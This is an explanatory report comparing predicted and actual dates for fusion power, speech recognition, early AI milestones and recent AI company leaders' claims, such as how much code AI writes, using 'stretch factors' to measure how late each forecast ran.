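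TAE also chose a particularly hard approach. Its preferred fuel, hydrogen and boron, has to be heated to about 3 billion °C, and almost everyone Grossman interviewed doubted that it would work. General Fusion, a Canadian rival, uses the easier standard fuel and is also late. Its founder, Michel Laberge, gave his date only when pressed, and said that a decade "would be a good timeline to have", which is more a hope than a forecast. In 2021 the company announced a demonstration plant in England, planned for 2025, but it hasn't built it. Despite the delays, both companies have listed on Nasdaq, according to World Nuclear News' *Fusion industry raised USD4.5 billion in past year, report says* (2026).

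Commonwealth Fusion Systems, which grew out of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), has slipped less. IEEE Spectrum's *5 Big Ideas for Making Fusion Power a Reality* reported that its reactor design was on track to exceed break-even by 2025. The company now expects its SPARC machine to do so in 2027, which would make the factor about 1.3. It also promised less than Helion, because SPARC only has to get net energy from its fuel and won't generate electricity. In 2018 the company and MIT spoke of putting fusion power on the grid in 15 years, and in 2025 the company still expected its first power plant, in Virginia, in the early 2030s.

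### Helion's changing milestones

Helion has named more dates than its competitors, and has changed what the dates refer to. In 2014 its chief executive, David Kirtley, said it could break even in three years, according to its investor Y Combinator. Helion (2021) announced $500 million in new funding, with up to $1.7 billion more if it reached certain milestones, and planned to demonstrate net electricity with Polaris in 2024. By May 2023, Helion (2023) had dropped the word "net" and expected Polaris only to "demonstrate the ability to produce electricity in 2024".

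Helion now says that "net" was less clear than it had intended and didn't fit the prototype's commercial purpose. Helion's *Converting fusion energy into electricity* describes the goal as making fusion energy and turning "a portion of it" into electricity in the machine's capacitors, which store the energy for each pulse. This is much easier than producing net electricity. If Polaris used 50 MJ per pulse and recovered 45, of which 1 came from fusion, it would meet the new goal while losing 5 MJ each time. Neuhauser (2026), in *Helion quietly shifts goalpost on fusion energy*, points out that "net electricity" is a common term in the field with a specific meaning, so confusion is a weak reason for dropping it.

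Polaris has still made progress. Helion's *News & media* reports two results, neither of which is electricity generation: measurable fusion of deuterium and tritium, the standard fusion fuel, and a plasma at 150 million °C, up from 100 million °C in the previous prototype.

Helion's most important deadline has not yet arrived. In 2023 the company agreed to supply Microsoft with electricity from a plant that would be online by 2028 and reach at least 50 megawatts after a one-year ramp-up. ImpactAlpha's *Microsoft's off-take agreement with Helion signals fusion energy is within reach* relays Kirtley's statement that the contract is binding and has financial penalties, which make it stronger evidence of the company's confidence than a prediction in an interview. In 2026 Helion removed from its website the prediction that the plant, Orion, would begin producing electricity by 2028. It now promises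 "initial operations" that year without defining the term. Jackie Siebens, its public affairs director, told a conference that Orion would "in no universe" reach 50 megawatts in full operation in 2028.

Her admission changes the schedule less than it seems to, because a plant that started in late 2028 and took a year to ramp up would always have reached full power in 2029. The bigger change is from promising "electricity" to promising "operations". Siebens said the contract requires Orion to be connected to the grid and begin operations by the end of 2028, and Neuhauser couldn't establish whether that includes supplying any power. Helion might therefore satisfy its contract without supplying electricity by 2028, which is the promise most people remember. Later that month, TechSpot's *Fusion startups keep promising power plants, the physics still says otherwise* (2026) still described the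 plan as electricity for Microsoft by 2028.

Two physicists doubt that the design will work at all. Timothée Nicolas calculated that a machine like Polaris probably wouldn't produce enough fusion energy to cover its losses, and told Neuhauser that Helion's assumptions seemed "wrong by orders of magnitude". Karl Lackner questioned whether the fuel's nuclei can stay much hotter than the electrons around them, as Helion needs. Helion replies that it recovers energy far more efficiently than older estimates allow, and before the nuclei cool. Only measurements from Polaris can settle the dispute, and Neuhauser notes that Helion generally shares less of its research than its competitors. Investors don't seem discouraged. A week after Neuhauser's article, Helion added $35 million to its latest funding round (Stiffler, 2026, *Helion funding round grows to $500M*).

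### A small, unfinished sample

The evidence is limited because only ten predictions, from six companies, have come due, and four of the ten are Helion's. None of the predicted events has happened, so each prediction has only a minimum stretch factor. The median of these minimums is 1.6, so the true median must be at least that, but it could be 2 or 20. The misses also aren't independent, since one hard problem in plasma physics could delay several companies at once. Most companies have named dates in the 2030s, which nobody can score yet.

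### The industry's yearly survey

The Fusion Industry Association, a trade body, has asked companies every year since 2021 when fusion will first supply electricity to a grid, and their answers have hardly changed.

| Edition | Companies surveyed | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 23 | Most say the 2030s |
| 2022 | – | About three in four say the 2030s |
| 2025 | 53 | Over half say the early 2030s; over three-quarters say by the end of the decade |
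| 2026 | 56 | About 70% say by the 2030s |

*Fusion industry predicts electricity generation by the 2030s* (Banks, 2021) reports the 2021 answer, *Fusion energy expected in early 2030s indicates survey* (Jones, 2025) reports the 2025 answer, and *Private investment in fusion firms jumps by $4.5bn* (Physics World, 2026) reports the latest.

This looks much better than the self-driving surveys, in which the expected date slipped by about a year every year, but answers grouped by decade are too coarse to rule out the same slippage. If the typical company said 2030 in 2021 and 2034 in 2025, its date slipped by a full year every year, yet both answers would have counted as "the 2030s". Based on these summaries, the median answer could have moved up to nine years earlier or up to five years later between 2021 and 2025.

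The fall from over 75% (at least 40 companies) in 2025 to about 70% (about 39) in 2026 doesn't mean much. The sample also changed, as six companies joined and three withdrew (Nuclear Industry Association, 2026). The wording may differ too, since Jones describes when companies expect to deliver power themselves, while Physics World refers to the first fusion plant, whoever builds it. The Fusion Industry Association's chief executive wrote in its *2025 Global Fusion Industry Report* (2025) that fusion was no longer "a dream that is perennially deferred". The survey can't yet show whether he is right, but it will by the mid-2030s.

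### Published estimates since 1985

Researchers' estimates go back further. In *How Many Years Away is Fusion Energy?*, Takeda, Keeley and Managi (2023) collected 45 texts from 1985 to 2022 containing estimates of how many years away fusion was. They separated estimates for a first demonstration plant from those for a commercial plant, and fitted lines and curves to each group. Their main result is that fusion was estimated to be 19.3 years away 30 years before the study, 28.3 years away 20 years before, 27.8 years away 10 years before, and 17.8 years away at the time of the study. They conclude that the joke about fusion always being 30 years away is wrong.

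Those figures come from the curve for demonstration plants. If "now" is 2022, the implied arrival dates are about 2011, 2030, 2040 and 2040. The date moved back by nearly two years per year in the first decade and one year per year in the second, then stayed the same. The first decade fits the recollection of Peter Turchi, a plasma physicist with 60 years in the field. Turchi (2022) writes in *Fusion power's future* that the reactor was 10 years away when the research programmes were 10 years old, 20 years away when they were 20 years old, and so on. Taken literally, this means the date slipped by two years per year.

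The data are too weak to support much of this. The straight-line trends aren't statistically significant (p = 0.21 for demonstration plants and 0.17 for commercial ones), although the curves are. Only one of the 23 demonstration estimates dates from before 2000, so the figure for 30 years ago depends largely on the shape of the curve. The authors acknowledge that their search wasn't systematic.

The larger problem is that Takeda and colleagues counted about a dozen texts that only repeat some version of the joke that fusion is always a certain number of years away. They recorded one of these, a 2011 book that set out "to dispel the notion that fusion is always 50 years away", as an estimate of 50 years. They defend this by arguing that an author who repeats the joke chooses which number to repeat. They also recorded a 2020 text about a burning plasma, expected in 2035 at the earliest, as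 an estimate for a demonstration plant, which is a different milestone. Takeda, who is also chief strategist of a fusion start-up, repeated the 17.8-year figure to Gizmodo as a sign of progress. It is fairer to say that published views of fusion grew more pessimistic until the 2000s and have grown more optimistic since.

### Public projects have slipped too

ITER, an experimental reactor that an international consortium is building in southern France, does not have to attract investors. It is meant to get ten times as much energy out of its plasma as the heating puts in, and will never supply a grid. Grossman reported in 2015 that its date for full-power operation had slipped from 2016 to 2027, though the original 2016 date was for first plasma, an easier milestone. In 2024 ITER's managers scheduled the start of operation with deuterium and tritium for 2039. The date had moved from 2027 to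 2039 in under nine years, a faster rate of slippage than TAE's.

The National Ignition Facility opened in 2009, seven years late and at almost double its budget. Its managers set a target date of September 2012 for getting more energy out of the fuel than the lasers delivered. The facility did this in December 2022, so the time from opening stretched by a factor of about 4. This is one of the few final stretch factors in fusion, and it comes from a government laboratory.

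Investor incentives therefore can't fully explain why fusion is late. Public and private teams are both building new kinds of machines, and public managers have their own reasons for optimism, since a short schedule helps to get a project approved. But ITER's delays don't show that investors have no effect. Comparing dates that public and private researchers gave at the same time is more helpful for judging that. In 2015 Stewart Prager, then head of the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory, correctly told Grossman that commercial fusion was impossible within 10 years, and predicted that it would reach the grid in the 2040s. At the time, Helion was promising a commercial reactor within six years, and TAE and General Fusion were talking about a decade.

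A gap that wide suggests that something besides the shared technical difficulty made the companies' dates earlier, perhaps the need to raise money or founders' unusual confidence in their designs. The gap has since narrowed, largely because public bodies have moved their dates closer to the companies'. Britain plans a government-backed plant by 2040, and in 2021 the US National Academies laid out a path to a pilot plant by the same year. Some specialists think both groups are too optimistic. The Belfer Center's *Notes on the Recent Hype about Imminence of Commercial Fusion Energy* (2024, updated January 2026) disputes that commercial fusion will arrive even in the next 10 to 20 years.

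## How did predictions about speech recognition and early artificial intelligence turn out?

Computers took about twice as long to transcribe speech well as Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, predicted. They took about four times as long to beat the world chess champion as Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two pioneers of artificial intelligence, predicted. Both have now happened, so these stretch factors are final, while nearly all of those for fusion are still minimums. The prediction that people would talk to their computers instead of typing has done worse, because it still hasn't come true.

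### What Gates and others predicted about speech

Gates predicted that computers would recognize speech accurately, that ordinary computers would come with speech recognition, and that people would use it more than the keyboard. These three predictions turned out very differently, though people often retell them as one.

In his 1995 book *The Road Ahead*, excerpted in an Elon University database of predictions, Gates wrote that computers could already follow a few set commands such as "Call my sister". He said that deciphering an arbitrary sentence was much harder but would become possible "in the next 10 years". On 1 October 1997, he said that within ten years "we will have perfected speech recognition and speech output well enough" for them to become a standard part of the interface (Schreiber, 2006, *Bill Gates’ predictions about speech recognition*).

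Techdirt's *Bill Gates Still Believes Speech Will Replace Keyboards* (2008) cited the 1997 quotation as evidence for its headline. A reader correctly objected in the comments that Gates had described people using speech and keyboards together. But the technology journalist Forbes (1997), in *Speak Now, or Hold Your PC*, reported a bolder prediction by Gates that speech would soon be the main way of controlling a PC.

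Gates made his clearest prediction about the use of speech recognition in a talk at Carnegie Mellon University in February 2008. Gates (2008), in *College Tour*, said there would be "more searches done through speech than through the keyboard five years from now", but he also said, "I'm not saying that the keyboard goes away". CBS News headlined its report *Microsoft Says Goodbye To Keyboards*.

Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu, made a similar prediction in September 2014. VentureBeat's *AI expert predicts half of web searches will soon be speech* (2014) quotes him as expecting that in five years "50 percent of queries will be on speech or images". At the time, one in ten queries to Baidu was spoken. For speech alone to reach half, its share would have had to grow by 38% a year. Marketers later left out images and turned this into a prediction that half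 of all searches would be by voice by 2020.

| Speaker | Said | Claim | Date named | Outcome | Stretch factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gates | Nov 1995 | Computers can decipher an arbitrary sentence | 2005 | Matched people on one test in Oct 2016 | 2.1 |
| Gates | Oct 1997 | "Perfected" speech recognition | Oct 2007 | Matched people on one test in Oct 2016 | 1.9 |
| Gates | Oct 1997 | Speech a standard part of the interface | Oct 2007 | Built into Windows Vista in Jan 2007 | 0.9 |
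| Ray Kurzweil, inventor | 1999 | Most text created by speech | 2009 | Not by Dec 2021 | At least 2.1 |
| Gates | Feb 2008 | More searches by speech than by keyboard | Feb 2013 | Not by Dec 2021 | At least 2.8 |
| Ng | Sep 2014 | Half of queries by speech or images | Sep 2019 | No sign of it by Dec 2021 | At least 1.4 |

The last three rows stop at December 2021 because that is the date of the latest survey of speech researchers reported in *Progress and Prospects for Spoken Language Technology* (Moore and Marxer, 2023). The typical respondent did not expect most information searches on phones to be spoken until 2042, or most text to be spoken until 2050. The survey didn't ask about searching with images, so the verdict on Ng is less certain.

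Gates named many other dates. Tilkov (2005), in *See BillG follow the DRY Principle*, reproduces a blogger's summary of when Gates had said speech recognition would become mainstream. Its 18 entries range from 2001 to 2015 and don't move steadily in either direction. The summary is a joke at Gates's expense, and "mainstream" could mean availability or use, so it can't replace the original statements. In 2008, Gates conceded that computer scientists had missed the date by "a couple of decades or so". In an undated interview quoted in Microsoft's *Bill Gates on Speech Recognition*, he said it was hard to pick a date when speech would beat the keyboard, but he still expected speech to become mainstream within a decade.

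### How accurate recognizers became

Researchers usually measure accuracy by the word error rate. They compare the machine's transcript with a correct one and count the words it got wrong (*S*), left out (*D*) or added (*I*). If the correct transcript has *N* words, the rate is

$$\frac{S+D+I}{N}.$$

One standard test uses recorded telephone conversations between strangers. IBM's software had an error rate of about 43% on such calls in 1995 and 15% in 2004. At 15%, a ten-word sentence has about a one in five chance of being transcribed correctly, if errors are independent (0.85¹⁰ ≈ 0.20). Gates's 1995 prediction failed for ordinary conversation, although by 2005 commercial programs worked tolerably well for one practised user dictating in a quiet room. Dictation could still go badly wrong, as when Windows Vista transcribed a letter to "Mom" as "Dear aunt, let's set so double the killer delete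 select all" at a Microsoft demonstration in July 2006.

Speech recognition accuracy improved quickly after researchers adopted deep neural networks around 2010. In October 2016 Microsoft announced that its software had reached an error rate of 5.9%, the same as the professional transcribers it tested. IBM reported 5.5% in March 2017, but its transcribers managed 5.1%, so it concluded that nobody had matched people yet. Microsoft reached 5.1% that August. Because the two groups of transcribers differed by 0.8 percentage points, Microsoft reached "human parity" in October 2016 by its own benchmark but in August 2017 by IBM's.

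Both companies' claims applied to one kind of recording. In 2020, Stanford researchers tested recognizers from five large technology companies on interviews and found average error rates of 19% for white speakers and 35% for Black speakers. The speech researchers surveyed in 2021 gave 2030 as their median date for when recognizers would match an average human transcriber, so they evidently didn't consider the problem solved.

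Speech recognizers now caption video calls and write up meetings and medical appointments. Most users would probably say the technology works, but "perfected" is a high standard. Researchers who tested Whisper, a free recognizer that OpenAI released in 2022, found that about 1% of its transcripts contained whole phrases that nobody had said. Holding Gates to the word "perfected" would give him a stretch factor well above 1.9.

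### The companies selling dictation

In 1997 there were good reasons for optimism about speech recognition. Dragon NaturallySpeaking, the first commercial program for continuous dictation, came out that April, and IBM's ViaVoice followed in June (Moore, 2005, *Results from a Survey of Attendees at ASRU 1997 and 2003*). Users of earlier programs had to pause between words. Microsoft (2000) announced that the next version of Office would let people create and edit documents by dictation, and that version shipped in 2001.

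In the early 2000s, IBM's researchers set a target of building software that could recognize speech better than people by 2010. By IBM's own measurements, its software was still slightly worse than people in 2017.

Lernout & Hauspie, a Belgian company, bought Kurzweil's speech business in 1997 and Dragon in 2000, and was for a time the industry's biggest stock market success. It filed for bankruptcy protection in late 2000, after reporters found that much of its Korean revenue was fictitious, and a Belgian court convicted its founders of fraud in 2010. Its sales figures misled investors more than a forecast would have, because they seemed to show that customers were already buying speech software in large quantities.

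### Why people kept typing

Better accuracy didn't remove the main reasons for typing. Techdirt pointed out that an office full of people talking to their computers would be noisy, and that typing keeps what they write private. In Speech Technology's *Bill Opens the Gates for Speech*, the analyst Daniel Hong said he didn't expect people who could type to search by speech instead. These forecasts about habits held up well.

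Gates's evidence in 2008 was weaker than it looked. He said that Tellme, a company Microsoft owned, handled the vast majority of directory-assistance calls in the United States, and Speech Technology reports that Tellme processed 10 billion requests a year. Because people phoning for a number have no keyboard, the calls showed that they would speak to a machine when they had to, but were little evidence of whether they would choose to if they could type instead.

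Phones seemed more promising because their keys were so small. Jim Larson, a consultant interviewed for the same article, correctly predicted that the buttons would disappear, but touchscreens replaced them and people typed on those.

The researchers at Moore's 1997 workshop had anticipated this problem. According to Moore, many firmly believed that most PCs would get dictation software but were much less sure how many people would use it.

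### Roger Moore's surveys of speech researchers

Moore, a speech researcher at the University of Sheffield, has surveyed the field every six years since 1997. He gives people at a leading workshop a list of statements and asks them to write the year each will come true, or "never". The first list had 12 statements, including that more than half of new PCs would have dictation, that most telephone answering systems would accept speech, and that people would buy keyboards because they were hoarse from talking all day. Moore added eight statements in 2003 and six in 2009. The first three rounds had 81, 105 and 127 respondents.

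| Statement | 1997 | 2003 | 2009 | 2015 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than half of new PCs have dictation | 2000 | 2010 | 2015 | 2016 | 2020 |
| Voice recognition is common at home | 2007 | 2011 | 2020 | 2022 | 2022 |
| Accuracy equals an average human transcriber's | 2020 | 2030 | 2035 | 2030 | 2030 |
| Speech produces most text | – | 2100 | Never | 2050 | 2050 |
| Most searching on phones is by speech | – | – | 2025 | 2025 | 2042 |
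| Median for the first 12 statements together | 2010 | 2020 | 2028 | 2025 | 2030 |

Between 1997 and 2009, the overall median date slipped by 18 years, or 1.5 years for each year that passed. Some of that may reflect the share of "never" answers, which rose from 17% to 28%. Ten of the original statements had a median date in all three rounds, and the typical one slipped by 13 years, or just over a year for each year that passed, about as fast as the car industry's dates for autonomous vehicles. One respondent in 1997 answered every question with "in 10 years", adding that this answer had been valid 25 years earlier and would stay valid for another 25.

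From 2009 to 2021, the overall median slipped by only two years and the share of "never" answers fell to 2%, although only 21 people answered the last round.

The researchers' predictions were most accurate in 1997. If Microsoft's 2016 result counts, their date of 2020 gives a stretch factor of about 0.8, far better than Gates's. By 2009, seven years before Microsoft's announcement, they had moved the date later, to 2035, for a factor of about 0.3. They had become too pessimistic just before neural networks transformed the field. In 2003, 41% thought that most recognizers would never abandon hidden Markov models, the statistical method that then dominated, and 29% still thought so in 2009. Moore and Marxer report that the researchers' optimism in 2009 did not correlate with their years in the field, so experience doesn't seem to have affected it.

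They were less cautious than Gates, however, about speech on PCs. In 1997 they predicted that most new PCs would have dictation by 2000, whereas he allowed until 2007 for speech to become a standard feature, and he was right.

The 1997 answers were more negative than Moore had expected, and after discussing how funding agencies might react, the participants agreed not to publish them. The answers appeared in 2005, so for eight years the public could read Gates's forecast but not the researchers' prediction that human-level accuracy would come much later.

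### Chess, theorems and thinking machines

The best-known early predictions about AI came from researchers seeking funds, not from executives. The 1955 proposal asking the Rockefeller Foundation to fund the Dartmouth conference said that ten people could make a "significant advance" in a summer. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2014) treats the proposal as one of five case studies.

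In a January 1958 paper in *Operations Research*, Simon and Newell predicted that within ten years a digital computer would be "the world's chess champion, unless the rules bar it from competition" and would "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem". Two further predictions, about computer-composed music and psychological theories written as programs, are too vague to score. Simon had given the paper as a talk in November 1957, which is probably why the Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon* dates the chess prediction to that year.

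| Speaker | Said | Claim | Date named | Outcome | Stretch factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell | Jan 1958 | Computer is world chess champion | Jan 1968 | Deep Blue beat the champion in May 1997 | 3.9 |
| Simon and Newell | Jan 1958 | Computer discovers and proves an important theorem | Jan 1968 | Between 1976 and 2026, depending on the criteria | 1.8 to 6.9 |
| Simon | 1965 | Machines can do any work a man can | 1985 | Not yet | At least 3 |
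| Marvin Minsky | 1967 | Artificial intelligence "substantially solved" | About 1997 | Arguably in the 2020s | At least 1.8 |
| Minsky (disputed) | Nov 1970 | A machine with average human intelligence | 1978 at the latest | Arguably in the 2020s | At least 6 |

The chess prediction is one of the easiest in this record to score. According to AGIRecord, a website that catalogues AI predictions, the best programs of 1968 played well below master level. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the reigning champion, 39.3 years after the paper appeared. It didn't take his title because computers can't enter the championship, an exception the prediction had allowed for. The prediction still failed in 1968, because no program could have won even if the rules had let it compete.

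The theorem is much harder to date. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any map, using a computer to check far more cases than a person could. That theorem was certainly important, but the two men had devised the proof themselves. In 1996 a program called EQP found a proof of the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem open since the 1930s. The program found the argument itself, so 1996 is a reasonable date. That gives a factor of 3.9, the same as for chess.

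A strict judge could object that the computer didn't discover the result, since people had already stated the conjecture, or that few mathematicians outside the area cared about it. By late 2026 AI had proved major conjectures that had been open for decades, which met the objection about importance. The prediction came true, but the date varies by half a century depending on how one reads "discover" and "important."

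Simon went further in a 1965 book, *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management*, where he wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable of doing any work a man could do. He distinguished capability from adoption, arguing that people would keep many jobs because employing them would still be relatively cheap. His deadline passed more than 40 years ago, and robots still can't do much of the manual work that people find easy.

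Minsky, who co-founded MIT's AI laboratory, wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. In the table, a generation is 30 years. If one accepts that current models meet his description, his final factor is about 2, which is better than Simon's record.

In November 1970 the journalist Brad Darrach quoted Minsky in *Life* magazine making a more extreme prediction, that a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being would exist in three to eight years. Minsky said he had been misquoted, so the quote shouldn't count against him without better evidence. The prediction has also become bolder in retelling. In a comment on Techdirt's 2008 article, a reader remembered Minsky predicting that machines would *surpass* human intelligence in perhaps three years.

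The press had been just as excited about the perceptron, an early neural network that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt designed with money from the US Navy. In July 1958 the *New York Times* reported that the Navy had revealed the "embryo" of a computer that it expected to walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its own existence. The Navy had only shown an ordinary IBM computer learning to tell whether a square was on the left or right of a card. The article also predicted that later perceptrons would recognize people and translate speech instantly. Neural networks now do both, but the article gave no date for either, so neither prediction has a stretch factor.

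### AI as a business

Companies began selling AI in earnest in the 1980s, as expert systems. These programs applied hundreds or thousands of rules that engineers wrote after interviewing specialists. The best known, XCON, checked computer orders at Digital Equipment Corporation, which estimated that the program saved it tens of millions of dollars a year. New firms sold tools for building such systems and special computers to run them.

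XCON worked, but its success at one narrow task was a poor predictor of how widely expert systems would spread. They were expensive to keep up to date and failed on cases their rules didn't cover. The market for the specialized computers that ran them collapsed in 1987, when ordinary workstations could run the same software for less.

IBM announced its first Watson medical products on schedule, but they were much less useful than the publicity had suggested. Watson beat two champions at the television quiz *Jeopardy!* in February 2011. That week IBM and the speech company Nuance said they expected to have commercial medical products in 18 to 24 months. IBM announced its first ones almost exactly 24 months later, though with different partners, so the stretch factor is about 1. The MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas spent $62 million on a Watson system that it never used to treat patients,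 and in 2022 IBM agreed to sell most of its health data business.

Half a century earlier, IBM had reasons to play down what computers would do. In the 1950s its own researchers wrote programs that played draughts and proved theorems in geometry. According to histories of AI, shareholders complained about frivolous research, and the marketing department worried about customers who found "electronic brains" frightening. Around 1960 an internal report advised the company to end its broad support for AI. IBM did so, and its salespeople assured customers that computers could do only what people told them to.

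These accounts rely heavily on participants' recollections, but they suggest that commercial incentives don't always produce hype. Modest claims helped IBM sell machines to managers who might fear for their own jobs, but a start-up looking for investors doesn't have the same reason to be modest.

### A study of 95 dated predictions

Famous quotations are a poor sample of predictions. Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines*, for example, lists 23 forecasters, all but one of them too optimistic, but it includes only predictions that failed. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, used a broader collection of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for something like human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year, using the midpoint of any range.

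The study found that 21 of 62 expert predictions (34%) and 13 of 33 non-expert ones (39%) put human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. A date about 20 years away is attractive because it makes the predictor's work seem relevant but won't embarrass her for most of her career. The study didn't support the popular theory that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. Only 12 of 55 predictions (22%) fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

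The comparison between experts and non-experts rested on a mistake. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* explains that Armstrong and Sotala had used a spreadsheet column that recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority or on something else, such as a model. The spreadsheet had no column for expertise itself, so an expert who gave reasons could count as a non-expert. Marcus Hutter, an AI theorist, was among the non-experts, while Darrach, the *Life* journalist, was among the experts. Several people, including Rodney Brooks and Kurzweil, were in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agree that this was an error.

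AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts, sorted the predictors by occupation instead, and Armstrong recalculated the results.

| Group | Predicted AI 10–25 years ahead | Predicted AI over 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on artificial general intelligence (AGI) | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

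After the data were corrected, people still tended to choose a date 10 to 25 years away, except for those outside the field, but the groups' predictions no longer looked alike. In the corrected set of 65 predictions, described in AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, the median date in predictions made since 2000 was 2033 for the 13 AGI researchers and 2051 for the 16 other AI researchers. Both groups are small. Neither date has arrived, so the data can't yet show which group predicted better. The AGI researchers' earlier date could reflect bias, if only optimists go into AGI research, or better information.

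AI Impacts also compared these public statements with surveys of similar people. Survey respondents predicted dates roughly a decade later, but the gap varied between groups. In one set of interviews, AI researchers' median date was 11 years later than the median in researchers' public statements, while AGI researchers' median was two years earlier. People with surprising views may be more likely to state them publicly, which could help explain the difference.

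All six predictions from before 1980 gave a shorter wait than the overall median of 30 years, which would happen by chance only 1.6% of the time (0.5⁶). But AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* notes that a larger survey from the same period was not unusually optimistic. So Simon and Minsky were probably bolder than most of their colleagues.

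## Which claims by AI company leaders since 2023 have come true?

Most of AI company leaders' predictions for 2025 did not come true on time, but several of their predictions for 2026 already have. Their late predictions were usually months late, whereas many carmakers' predictions were years late. The most disputed prediction is about how much code AI writes.

### Amodei's 90% of code

In March 2025 Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, spoke at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. He described a world in which AI writes "90 percent of the code" and said, "I think we'll be there in three to six months." He added that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where AI writes "essentially all of the code". He said human programmers would still have to decide what a program was for, how to design it and whether the design was secure.

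Amodei's 90% claim is a best guess and can be scored, but he said only that the twelve-month outcome "may" happen. Some coverage dropped the "may". *Tech leaders at Anthropic, IBM, and Meta warn that AI is coming* (Fore, 2025) quoted it accurately, but the caption under Amodei's photograph had him saying that AI would be writing all code in a year. Amodei also said he was "maybe 70 or 80 percent" confident, but he was talking about his broader expectations for AI, not the code.

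In October 2025 Amodei told Salesforce chief executive Marc Benioff that some people thought the prediction was wrong, but that it was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and several companies it worked with. When Benioff asked whether he meant 90% of all the code at Anthropic, Amodei narrowed the claim to "many teams" and said "not uniformly". A month earlier he had given the figure as "70, 80, 90%".

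Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* disputed the claim. Redwood, an AI safety non-profit, drew partly on private conversations with Anthropic employees to estimate that AI wrote about half of the lines Anthropic merged into the code that other employees use or customers receive. A minority of teams had reached 90%. The company-wide share was probably closer to 90% than to 50% if all useful code was counted, including single-use scripts.

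The figures rose in 2026. Nolan's *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code* (2026) reported that in January an Anthropic spokesperson gave a company-wide range of 70% to 90%, while Boris Cherny, the head of Anthropic's Claude Code product, said "pretty much 100%". In June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged in May. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reported that the company's leaders put the share above 90% if scripts and experimental code were included. LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026), which covered Anthropic's later prospectus for its stock market listing, gave the share as 90% in its headline.

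| Date | Who gave the figure | AI's share of Anthropic's code | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before Feb 2025 | Anthropic | Low single digits | Merged code |
| Sep 2025 | Amodei | "70, 80, 90%" | Not stated |
| Oct 2025 | Redwood | About 50% | Merged code |
| Jan 2026 | Anthropic spokesperson | 70–90% | Not stated |
| May 2026 | Anthropic | Over 80% | Merged code |
| Jun 2026 | Anthropic's leaders | Over 90% | Merged code, scripts and experiments |
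| Oct 2026 | LeMagIT, on the prospectus | 90% | Not stated |

Whether Amodei was right depends on whose code he meant and which code counts. The factors below use the six-month end of his range.

| Reading | True by September 2025? | Stretch factor |
|---|---|---|
| All the code that anyone writes | No | At least 3.5 if still untrue |
| Code merged at Anthropic | No | About 2.4 to 3.3 |
| All useful code at Anthropic | Possibly close | At most about 2.5 |

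Amodei spoke of "the code" in general, which most naturally means all code, and on that reading he was badly wrong. Microsoft's chief executive said in April 2025 that AI was generating about 30% of his company's code. Nolan also cites a study in *Science*, with data ending around the start of 2025, which found that AI had written about 29% of the Python functions that American programmers posted on GitHub, a code-sharing site. Both figures are older than September, but the share is very unlikely to have tripled in a few months.

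The prediction that AI would write 90% of all code may have come true since. Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026) conceded in March that AI might well be writing 90% of new lines or more, although its writer had saved the prediction for a year expecting to laugh at it. Nobody has a reliable worldwide count, and AI produces lines with so little effort that a few heavy users could outweigh many people typing by hand.

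Redwood chose the more charitable reading of Amodei's prediction, that he meant Anthropic's own code. If the 90% in LeMagIT's headline refers to merged code, Anthropic reached that level between May and October 2026, 14 to 20 months after the prediction. Redwood had guessed 9 to 15 months, so its guess was probably slightly optimistic too.

Redwood also suggested treating Amodei's words as a 65% chance of reaching 90% within six months. That forecast gets a Brier score of 0.42, worse than the 0.25 for a forecast of 50%. Redwood was more troubled by Amodei's reluctance to admit the miss than by the miss, and said it would trust a precise figure in an Anthropic technical report more than his remarks in interviews.

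Amodei returned to the subject on the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026. He said that AI had reached the 90% level "at least at some places", but called it "a very weak criterion" and complained that people thought he had meant 90% fewer software engineers. He has a point, because he had said in March 2025 that programmers would still have work to do. Jessica Taylor's *2025 in AI predictions*, which grades forecasts by many people, marked his claim false "in the relevant sense" because the number of lines isn't a relevant metric. That is a little unfair, since Amodei was predicting how much code AI would write, but his prediction of the amount was also wrong.

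Having AI write 90% of the code doesn't make programmers ten times as productive. Redwood guessed that it would make Anthropic's engineers less than twice as productive. Anthropic reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but said this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. In a March 2026 poll of 130 of its research staff, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Claude as they would without AI. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower.

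### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI's automated research intern, due by September 2026, is the clearest example of a claim that came true, although the company judged the result itself and had only partly defined in advance what would count.

The only measurable detail in Altman's October 2025 post was that the intern would run on hundreds of thousands of GPUs, the chips that power AI models. The definition that OpenAI published with its verdict doesn't mention GPUs. But the length of the tasks was public six months before OpenAI declared success. In March 2026, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, described the intern in MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (2026) as a system that could take on tasks "that would take a person a few days".

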